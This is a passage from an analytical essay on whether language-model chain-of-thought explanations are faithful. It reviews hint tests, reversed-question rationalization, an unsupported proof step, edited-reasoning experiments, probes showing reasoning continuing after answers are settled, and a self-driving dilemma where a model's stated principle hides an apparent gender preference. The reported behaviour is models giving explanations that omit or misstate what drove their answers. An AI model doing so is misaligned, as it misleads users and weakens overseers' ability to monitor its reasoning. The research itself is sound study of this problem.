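| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledged the professor's opinion less often than most other hints when Claude Sonnet 4 judged their chains of thought, but more often than any other hint when acknowledgments were counted by searching for phrases. This is probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor's opinion and then defend the same answer on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to look for reasoning that depended on the hint.

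The same difficulty affects comparisons between studies. Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the company may have updated the model, and that the new judge had a looser standard. A model therefore has no single faithfulness rate, because how often its explanations are found to omit an influence depends on which influence is tested and who judges the explanations.

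A reasoning model also produces two texts, a chain of thought and then an answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared in both texts 32.4% of the time, only in the chain of thought 55.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss most of the cases where the chain of thought contained such words. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of 819 answers, although 93% of its chains of thought contained the words.

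The search was crude, however. Its word lists included "source" for the tag hint and "evaluation" for the grader hint. Such ordinary words could easily appear for unrelated reasons in a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words. Some of the difference between the two texts may therefore reflect their length.

### Rationalization without a hint

Users sometimes reveal which answer they expect, but few questions include a stolen answer key. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful explanations in models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then repeated the question with the two things in reverse order.

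When asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and that the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere. It correctly answered no. By the same reasoning, the Salar is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model wrote that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense, and again answered no.

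Gemini usually answered no to each question, 198 times out of 200 for the first and 126 out of 200 for the second. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a user who had asked only one of the questions would have had no reason to be suspicious. Neither explanation mentions the order of the names, which seems to have affected the answer.

The study covered 4,834 such pairs and 15 models, with ten answers to every question. To exclude random variation, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model scored at least 50 percentage points higher on one question than on the other, and its general lean toward yes or no on that type of question could explain the worse result. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when allowed to reason at length. The researchers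 estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates are hard to distinguish from zero. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

Another possibility is that the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls. For example, a model might recall the wrong release date for a film when the film comes first in the question and the right date when it comes second. In the first case, its explanation would be wrong about the release date but might be faithful, because the model did use that date.

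Faulty recall could account for many cases, since in about half of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the stated facts changed but the type of argument did not. The researchers doubt that it is the main cause, because the facts tended to change in whichever direction suited the model's usual answer. They also found signs of the lean toward yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began. Faulty recall cannot explain the pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. These made up 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs.

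Another kind of unfaithful explanation appeared in answers to difficult mathematics problems. One problem, from the Putnam competition for university students, asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have found, "after careful examination of the constraints", that larger values of *n* have no solutions. The final answer was correct, but the chain of thought contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, the model judged it invalid.

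### Incomplete or false

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it by other means. For an explanation to be faithful, they require its stated steps to be relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would affect the answer. The answer must also depend on the stated reasoning. Finally, the explanation must be complete, which means it includes every factor critical to the answer, though not every internal computation.

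They add that the reasoning should be sound. This is odd, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail that requirement. They admit this, but still list soundness among the necessary conditions.

They also tried to find out how many researchers take chains of thought at face value. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, as of June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, read extracts and sorted the papers by how much they relied on chains of thought for interpretability. In 217 of them, a central method or safety argument would fail if the chain of thought did not reflect the model's real computation. These included 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous robots. The total is an estimate because it depends on a language model's reading of extracts, but the researchers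 checked the medical and robotics papers more thoroughly.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) respond to an earlier version of the paper. They object that the hint test doesn't distinguish an incomplete explanation from a false one. A language model carries out many computations at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of text, so it has to leave something out. On their view, a chain of thought that omits the professor may still describe part of the real reasoning.

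They first repeated the hint test on three small models and got the usual result, with at least 80% of explanations failing to mention the hint. Then they asked each question 128 times and estimated how likely a model was to mention the hint at least once in several attempts. Google's Gemma had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference to how likely the models were to mention hints that used a tag or marked the answer with black squares.

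Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that many explanations that don't mention the professor are merely incomplete. But random mentions could also produce such a rise. If a model mentioned the professor at random in 15% of its explanations, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%, though a user normally reads only one explanation. The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but it doesn't show that the explanations without a mention described the real reasoning and left him out for brevity.

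Their other main evidence is better. They took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint, but which did not mention it, and gave them back to the model with the hint removed from the question. If the text had no effect on the answer, the model should have been no more likely to give the hinted answer than with its original chain of thought. With the professor hint, the probability of that answer went up in all three models, so the text was passing on some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. With the tag hint, most of the influence did not pass through the text. Tests that edit a chain of thought gave further evidence that many explanations that don't mention the hint still affect the answer.

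This evidence counts against the view that the chain of thought is always written for show, but it doesn't establish that the text gives the real reasons. A doctor might hear a colleague's guess, look for symptoms that fit it, and become more confident as she finds them. The symptoms help cause her diagnosis, but if she gives them as her only reasons, nobody will learn that the guess led her to look for them.

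The numbers also need some caution because the model that judged whether explanations mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions that Zaman and Srivastava identified by hand. They therefore repeated some of their tests on explanations that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues describe some chains of thought as lossy rather than false, such as when a model used a shortcut without mentioning it. They differ from Zaman and Srivastava in counting a critical omission as unfaithful.

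Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants the explanation for. Suppose a diagnostic system receives a scan and a letter from the family doctor naming the disease she suspects. The system gives the same diagnosis, and its explanation describes a shadow on the scan without mentioning the letter. A radiologist who wants to know where to look may still find this incomplete explanation useful. But if the hospital wanted an independent second opinion, the omission is serious, because the system may have repeated the letter's diagnosis whatever the scan showed. Under the proposal that explanations need contracts, the same explanation could meet the radiologist's contract but not the hospital's.

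The hint test is designed so that the omissions it finds are of the serious kind. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so a reader who believed the stated reasons were sufficient would mispredict its behavior.

### Whether people get an easier test

If people also give reasons that did not produce their choices, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. John Zerilli and colleagues raised this possible double standard in 2019. Patients trust doctors and defendants accept judges' rulings, though no one checks the doctors' or judges' brains for the true cause of a decision.

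Barez and colleagues think the higher standard is fair. They point out that people in critical professions face other checks, such as licensing and official documents. Training can also make a model's stated reasoning differ from its actual reasoning, even by accident, and people don't normally undergo such training. And it is acceptable to inspect a model's internals in a way that it wouldn't be to inspect a judge's thoughts.

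The first of these replies is less convincing than the others, because users can ask a model the same question again with one detail changed, which they can't do with a judge. The reply amounts to a complaint that users of AI systems seldom do this.

The philosopher Uwe Peters offered a different reason in 2022. He holds that people who state their reasons also commit themselves to later conduct, and that AI explanations need not carry such a commitment. Suppose a manager tells an employee that she missed a promotion because she had no sales experience. He may be wrong about his own motives. But if she spends a year in sales and applies again, he will find it awkward to refuse her for the same reason, and her colleagues will remember what he told her. So even if his explanation was false, it can help her predict his next decision.

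Gemini's answers about the river lacked this. The model relied on hemispheres in one conversation and dismissed them in another, and nothing connected the two. Developers could supply some of the connection through training. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalizing a model for giving the same answer to two opposite questions. This would make its answers more consistent, but a user would need evidence that the training had worked on her kind of question. The manager might not keep his commitment either, so his employee would be wise to check whether he has kept his word before.

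Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the comparison with people fails at an earlier step. Zerilli has defended the idea that explanation tools show a model's reasons for its classifications. Graff replies that someone who acts for a reason has recognizable concerns and beliefs that make the decision look good to her, and that the models these tools explain do not meet this condition. He recommends treating the tools' output as causal explanations. His objection does not undermine the hint test, which measures only what made a difference to the answer and does not assume that the model has reasons in the human sense.

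### What a reader can learn from silence

These experiments show that nobody can assume an explanation is accurate, whether it comes from a person or a language model. They do not show that explanations carry no information. The hint test could not show this, because researchers apply it only to answers that the hint changed. To judge how informative a mention of the hint is, they would also need to know how often models mention hints that did not affect their answers.

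Suppose that 1,000 questions contain a hint and that the hint changes 300 of the answers. The explanation mentions the hint in 210 of these cases and omits it in 90, which is roughly the rate that Claude Sonnet 4 found in Young's experiment. Suppose also that the explanation mentions the hint in 280 of the 700 cases where the hint had no effect and omits it in the other 420. The figures for these 700 cases are invented.

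Before reading the explanation, a user should think there is a 30% chance that the hint changed the answer. If the explanation mentions the hint, the chance rises to 43% (210 out of 490). If it does not, the chance falls to 18% (90 out of 510), so a user who took the omission as proof that the hint had no effect would be wrong about one time in six. A user who reads the explanations is still better informed than one who does not. As in the hospital's audit, the explanations would be uninformative if they mentioned the hint equally often whether or not it changed the answer.

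Arcuschin and colleagues think a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a good one. A user who finds an invalid step has found a problem with the stated argument, even if the model reached its answer in some other way. If she finds nothing wrong, the answer may still have come from something the text leaves out.

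## Written reasoning that the model uses to reach its answer

Premise 2, that the user sees the explanation and not the reasoning, is true of an explanation that a model writes after its answer. But a model may need its chain of thought to reach the answer. The text is then part of the reasoning, and a person who reads it observes that part directly, as a teacher does when watching a pupil do long division on paper.

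### How text becomes part of a calculation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one, it passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of processing layers. It then adds the new token to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

where *S*ₖ is the text after *k* new tokens, *M* is the model and ⊕ means adding a token to the end. *S*₀ is the user's question. Only the text carries information from one round to the next. (Models do store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text.)

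Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each loss. Unless she writes down intermediate results, she will never get beyond what she can work out in ten seconds.

For a model, the number of layers sets this limit. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes theoretical work on problems that require a long series of dependent steps, such as determining whether a path connects two points in a large network. A standard model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve these problems in a single round once the network is large enough, but it can get around the limit by writing the steps down. The survey also describes components inside models that use the latest written step to produce the next one.

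Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36. It writes that 47 × 30 = 1,410, that 47 × 6 = 282, and that the total is 1,692. A researcher runs the model again, stops it after the second product, changes 282 to 292 and lets it continue.

If the model now answers 1,702, it has probably added the altered number to 1,410. The answer is wrong by exactly the ten that the researcher added, so the model used the written number as the partial product, as a reader would have assumed. An answer of 1,500 would be less informative, since it would show that the edit affected the answer, but perhaps only because an odd-looking step disrupted the calculation.

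If the model still answers 1,692, it may have written that 292 was a mistake, which means it used the text at least enough to find the error. It may also have recalculated the product without mentioning it, since the question is still in its input, or it may have had the answer before it wrote anything. In the last two cases the model didn't need the written product, although the original steps could still accurately describe what it did internally.

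Even if the model answers 1,702, its written reasoning doesn't show how it multiplied 47 by 6 to get 282. Similarly, someone watching a person write on a whiteboard can't see the ten seconds of thought behind each word.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran tests like this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences. The model is now old, but researchers still use versions of the tests.

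In one test, the researchers cut the model's chain of thought short and asked for the answer immediately. Having the full chain of thought rather than none changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions.

In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model got 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, although the correct answer was slightly closer to 6%. The model used the altered figure even though the question still contained the right one.

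Checking whether writing out the steps makes a model more accurate turned out to be a poor substitute for such tests of whether the model uses its text. Pan and colleagues report that writing out the steps improves accuracy mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, chains of thought raised the accuracy of Lanham's model by only about one percentage point, but its answers depended on the text more than they did in any other collection except the algebra problems.

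Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text helps the model in ways a reader would not see. A longer text gives a model more computation before it answers, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit of the reasoning did not come from the extra computation alone. To test whether the choice of words carried hidden information, they had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy hardly changed.

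In seven of the eight collections, a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the large model did. Models of all sizes also depended less on their written reasoning when adding short lists of numbers than when adding long ones. The likely reason is that a more capable model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out that the finding about size came from a single family of proprietary models.

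These tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, which does not establish that the text is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava use a version that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. This standard is lenient, because a model can depend on its text and still leave out the professor whose opinion influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to observe the model's real reasoning, so they could only rule out particular ways for the text to be unfaithful.

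### Harder tasks

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) studied when a wrong step carries through to the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or replaced a plus with a minus, while others were in words, such as a confident assertion that a wrong option was correct.

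They tested three small models on grade-school math problems, a broad academic exam and a set of harder reasoning puzzles. Google's Gemma alone produced 21,238 continuations. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy on each task in brackets.

| Model | Grade-school math | Academic exam | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
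| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed the altered step more often on tasks that were harder for them. The DeepSeek model, which is specialized for reasoning, rarely followed it. Jia and Mu think its training made it more likely to check its own steps.

When the answer stayed correct, the model had either ignored the altered step or openly corrected it. The study does not reliably show how often each happened. Another language model sorted these cases, and the share it classified as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

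At first, only the grade-school problems had received numerical alterations, so the comparison between tasks was not quite fair. Jia and Mu therefore tried numerical alterations on difficult multi-step arithmetic, where they misled Gemma 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on grade-school math. Alterations in words misled it 18.6% of the time on the difficult arithmetic and 6.5% on grade-school math. In Jia and Mu's statistical analysis, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of alteration for 0.8%. This probably understates the importance of the type, since numerical alterations misled Gemma more than three times as often as alterations in words on the difficult arithmetic.

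Jia and Mu consider their cleanest evidence to be the variation within the academic exam, where the format was always the same. Gemma followed the altered step in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts. But questions about global facts require knowledge more than long calculation, and a model that doesn't know the answer may adopt a confident false claim because nothing in its training contradicts it. The result shows that planted text can steer the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model relied on its own steps when nobody had tampered with them. The arithmetic results are more convincing on this point because the rest of the calculation depends on the altered number.

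Gemma's 3.9% on grade-school math doesn't show that its written steps were useless, because it could repair a single bad step using the question and the earlier steps. Jia and Mu's test detects whether a wrong step constrains what follows, but Lanham's cutting test is better at detecting whether a model needs its text.

Two people also checked a sample of the results by hand. In a random part of that sample, they found that errors had carried through in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The tasks still ranked in the same order, with 15% for the exam and none for grade-school math.

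None of the three models has more than about nine billion parameters, and a task that is hard for them may be easy for a larger model. So a result for one model and task may not hold for another. A hospital might learn from such tests that its system depends on its written steps when it calculates drug doses. It would still have to test whether the system also depends on them when it diagnoses a rash, and repeat the tests after the next upgrade.

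### Reasoning after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that much larger models also keep reasoning in writing when they no longer need to. The researchers compared three ways to find out early what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would answer. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the answer from the model's internal states. They also interrupted the model and made it answer, and had a different language model report whether the text so far contained a settled answer.

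On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the interruptions predicted the final answer accurately almost from the beginning, but the reader could not identify it until much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The difference between easy and hard questions was much larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

One question asked what people had meant by the term "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, the probe's confidence in one option was above 90%. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In 215 of 522 answers to exam questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

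A probe can detect information that the model does not use, like the whiskers in the network that labels cats as carnivores. The interruptions make that less likely here, because the model itself gave the same answers when it had to stop early. For questions like these, premise 2 seems right. The text may describe good reasons for the answer, but the model could reach the answer without writing them.

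However, reasoning that continues after the answer seems settled can still matter. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for an answer that fitted an older version of the language. Later, at step 38, the model's text addressed the version specified in the question, and the predicted answer changed too.

Boppana and colleagues also counted the places where a model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realization. They regard these remarks as signs of real uncertainty, and write in their summary that they occur almost exclusively in answers where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 show a weaker pattern, with the remarks making up 4.5% of steps in ordinary answers and 2.0% in answers where the probe was confident throughout. They also found that neither the remarks nor the shifts in the probe's prediction consistently came first.

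Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, goes further and argues that written reasoning was never really the model's own reasoning. On her view, it is text produced after the computation, alongside it, or only in small part through it. A strong model can solve a problem internally and then write something like a press release about the solution.

Research that she summarizes suggests a less sweeping conclusion. Tutek and colleagues removed the information in single reasoning steps from a model and found that only some steps mattered to its answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that the text's influence was confined to short stretches, and was stronger and more structured for problems that needed more computation. Position also seems to matter. In Jia and Mu's study, alterations a quarter of the way through the reasoning carried through to the answer 33.5% of the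 time, compared with 22.5% for alterations three quarters of the way through. A person who reads twenty steps may therefore be observing the real process in only a few of them, and can't tell from the text which ones.

### What the words stand for

Even if every step does affect the answer, the steps could mean something other than what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that calculates each number from the earlier ones has to read its own list to continue, but the list does not show the formula.

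Now imagine a program that adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would subtract ten from the last number and give the right answer, and changing the 24 would make that answer wrong. Editing the list would correctly show that the program uses it, but anyone who read the numbers literally would misunderstand all of them.

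Levy and colleagues think it likely that language models use codes more intricate than this one. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and the models still answered accurately. These experiments show that what the text says can differ from how the model uses it, but not that this is common in models without that training. Levy and colleagues also say without qualification that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, although much of the evidence they cite shows only that it is sometimes unfaithful. They also raise the possibility that models tend to use words with their ordinary meanings because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which would count against elaborate codes.

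Lanham's rewording test gives some support to that possibility, at least for one older model. But if a model used a code in which it wrote every number ten too high, a paraphrase that kept the numbers would also keep the code. The multiplication example is a stricter test. The written 282 is the correct product of 47 and 6, and when the researcher changes that number, the answer changes by exactly the same amount, so it is hard to see what else the number could stand for.

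A sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach", which Levy and colleagues suggest might encode something unrelated to reconsidering, is harder to check. In Boppana's counts, remarks like it were only half as common when the probe was confident throughout as when it wasn't. If they had nothing to do with uncertainty, they should be about equally common in both cases. This is modest evidence that such remarks have their ordinary meaning, but it comes from comparing many answers, so it doesn't show that any particular remark is sincere.

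So premise 2 is false for some chains of thought. Suppose tests have shown that a system's dose calculations depend on the figures it writes down. If a nurse sees that it has written 80 kilograms for a patient who weighs 60, she has found a fault in the calculation itself. She can expect the dose to be wrong even if the system has never made this mistake before, and she could not have learned that from its record of correct doses.

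However, the nurse's only evidence that the written weight affects the dose is that somebody changed such figures and observed what happened to the doses. A user who reads a small decision tree doesn't need this kind of evidence. The claim that a chain of thought is part of the model's reasoning is based on tests of behavior, so trust based on the chain of thought still depends on observed behavior, even though premise 2 fails.

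### How much a reader can learn now

According to Young, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it is not faithful. Young's count of words related to hints supports this. Such words appeared in the answer but not in the chain of thought in only 0.5% of cases, so people who read the reasoning missed almost nothing that the answer revealed about hints, and often learned more.

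The hint tests may also be a poor guide to longer reasoning. A model needs very little computation to copy a professor's answer, so it can easily do this without mentioning it. A calculation with thirty dependent steps would be much harder to do without writing down the steps, because the model may have no other way to carry results from one step to the next. A model that often doesn't mention the hints it uses could therefore still have to write down most of a difficult derivation.

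This advantage depends on people seeing the text and on models continuing to need it. Šekrst notes that some systems do not show users their raw reasoning. A person who reads a summary written afterwards is in the situation premise 2 describes, even if the model needed the original text to reach its answer.

Models' need to write out their reasoning may also change as developers build new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that monitorability, roughly how much an observer can detect from a model's reasoning, is lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which do more computation before writing each token by passing the text through the same layers repeatedly. It also reported that several safety experts feared other companies would extend the technique until models' reasoning steps were completely opaque.

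## What tests of explanations measure, and what explanations add to past behavior

If models write down less of their reasoning, people will depend more on the explanations that models give after answering. According to premise 3, the only evidence for such an explanation is how well similar explanations have done in tests. Some researchers would reject even that evidence, because they don't think the existing tests measure faithfulness at all.

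### Comparing outputs with outputs

One common test is the counterfactual edit, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model classifies whether one statement follows from another and explains its answer. A researcher then inserts a word or two into the statements and asks again. If the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

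*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives a simplified example in which a model judges whether one statement follows from another. The first statement is 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 (3! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 3), and the second is 3! = 2 × 3. The model correctly answers that the second follows from the first. When the second statement is changed to "3! = one times 2 × 3", the model answers that it neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, and explains that 2 × 3 = 3!. Adding "one times" changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention those words.

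In a test like this, the researcher sees only what the model writes. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests therefore measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Suppose one part of a network chose the answers and another part wrote the explanations, having learned from human writing which reasons usually go with which answers. The answers and explanations might match in every test, even though the explanations described nothing that happened in the part that chose the answers. Even looking inside the network might not show whether the explanations were faithful, because nobody has established how much the two processes can differ before an explanation stops being faithful.

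The two researchers also ran eight existing tests on 11 openly available models and five tasks. On pairs of statements like the one above, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, the weakest model, always passed two tests and always failed three others. It almost always gave the same answer whatever the researchers did, and some tests count an unchanged answer as a pass while others count it as a failure.

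These disagreements are a good reason to distrust any single score, but some of the tests may still measure an aspect of faithfulness. A test that deletes a model's reasoning and a test that adds a word to the question measure different things, so their results don't have to agree.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, CC-SHAP. It uses the SHAP method to calculate how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. CC-SHAP is the similarity between these two sets of contributions. It is 1 if the patterns are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

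For example, suppose a question has three words, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the answer but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the explanation. The model relied mainly on the first word when it answered and mainly on the third when it explained itself. Multiplying the lists word by word and adding the results gives 0.18. Dividing this by the product of the lists' lengths (the square roots of their sums of squares), which is 0.54, gives a score of 0.33. In the main results, which cover three tasks, models' average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35.

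Parcalabescu and Frank think CC-SHAP gets closer to a model's inner workings, though they say it still measures only self-consistency. It may not get much closer, because it also depends on how the model responds to altered inputs. SHAP calculates the shares by hiding parts of the input at random and recording how the output changes. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model might reasonably refer to the whole question to explain why one word in it was decisive.

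### What a changed answer reveals

Siegel, Camburu and colleagues reply in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that these tests do measure faithfulness. If a researcher changes an input and the model's answer shifts, she has learned that the model's true reasoning process depends on that input in this context. She can then check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a better test, since an earlier method for detecting a model's knowledge from its internal states often picked up unrelated features instead.

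Mechanics use the same kind of inference. If a four-cylinder engine is running badly, a mechanic can disconnect the spark plugs one at a time. The engine gets worse when she disconnects the plug in a working cylinder but doesn't change when she disconnects the plug in the faulty one, so she can learn something about what is going on inside the engine just by listening to it.

In an experiment by Siegel and colleagues, Llama 2 70B was given a text saying that three people were riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and had to judge the statement that the horses were scrawny. It assigned a 75% probability to the correct answer, that the text leaves this open. When the researchers changed the text to describe the horses as "joyous", the model assigned a 94.4% probability to the answer that the text contradicts the statement, and explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."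 This is bad reasoning, since a thin horse can be happy. But the explanation correctly identifies the word that changed the answer, and a user who read it would learn about a real flaw in the model.

The experiment doesn't show what the model did with the inserted word. As Parcalabescu and Frank note, Atanasova and colleagues had already acknowledged that the word might shift a model's focus to another part of the input, and that the answer might then rest on that part. So a counterfactual edit can show that an explanation is faithful about which inputs mattered without showing the steps between those inputs and the answer. That is enough for some contracts. A loan applicant who wants to know whether her address affected the decision doesn't need to know how the model processed it.

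This matters for the argument's last two premises. If Parcalabescu and Frank are right, nobody has any evidence that explanations are faithful, so premise 3 is too optimistic. If Siegel and colleagues are right, there is such evidence, but premise 4 is less damaging. The evidence is still observed behavior, but behavior in a well-chosen experiment can also be evidence about the process that produced it.

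Siegel and colleagues found a serious flaw in the counterfactual edit test. A model could pass every time by repeating the entire question as its explanation, since it would then never leave out the inserted word. An explanation is informative only if it also omits what didn't affect the answer, and the hint tests don't check for that either.

To fill it, the researchers recorded how far each inserted word shifted the model's probabilities, including when the answer stayed the same. They took half the sum of the changes, which comes to about 70 percentage points for "joyous". Then they calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the word. A correlation of zero would mean that a mention gave no indication of how much the word mattered. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

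| Task | Explanations that omitted a word that changed the answer | Correlation between effect and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Judging pairs of statements | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Finding the statement that defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The multiple-choice explanations look best in the first column and worst in the second. They tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer. A reader would have learned very little from them about what did affect it. The explanations for the pairs of statements were more informative, although they omitted decisive words slightly more often.

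### Predicting the next answer

According to the redundancy reading of the reduction claim, explanations add no information beyond past behavior. One can test this by comparing how well an observer can predict a system's answers to new inputs (its simulatability) with and without an explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this on a large scale. They wanted a test that would keep working on newer models, whose answers planted hints change less often. A model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer. It then reads about another patient who differs in no more than two respects, such as age and blood pressure, and predicts the first model's answer for that patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another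 with it.

An improvement of a few percentage points means more when there were few errors to begin with. The researchers therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they eliminate 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 0.30. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same score. A negative score means the predictor would have done better without the explanations.

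Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, breast cancer, income and whether an employee would leave her job. The results are averages over five predictors. Explanations improved predictions for every model. The normalized gain was lowest for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, at 11.0%, and highest for Gemma 3 4B, at 36.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%. Explanations from very small models helped less, but beyond that there was no clear benefit from size.

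No explanation could have raised the score to 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, which scored 35.6%, the researchers estimate that a perfect predictor of its usual answers would have scored 77.8%.

For the Qwen models, the only ones compared in this way, the explanations written for users were also more useful to the predictors than the raw chains of thought. The chains of thought were more than five times as long, which may have made the important factors harder to find. So a text can be closer to the process that produced an answer and still be less useful for predicting the next answer.

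### Sparing the women

The normalized gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means its explanations made predictions of its behavior less accurate overall.

In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight ahead, and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the principle still implied that the car should continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died both times. A preference for sparing women would account for both answers, while the stated principle accounts for only the first. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

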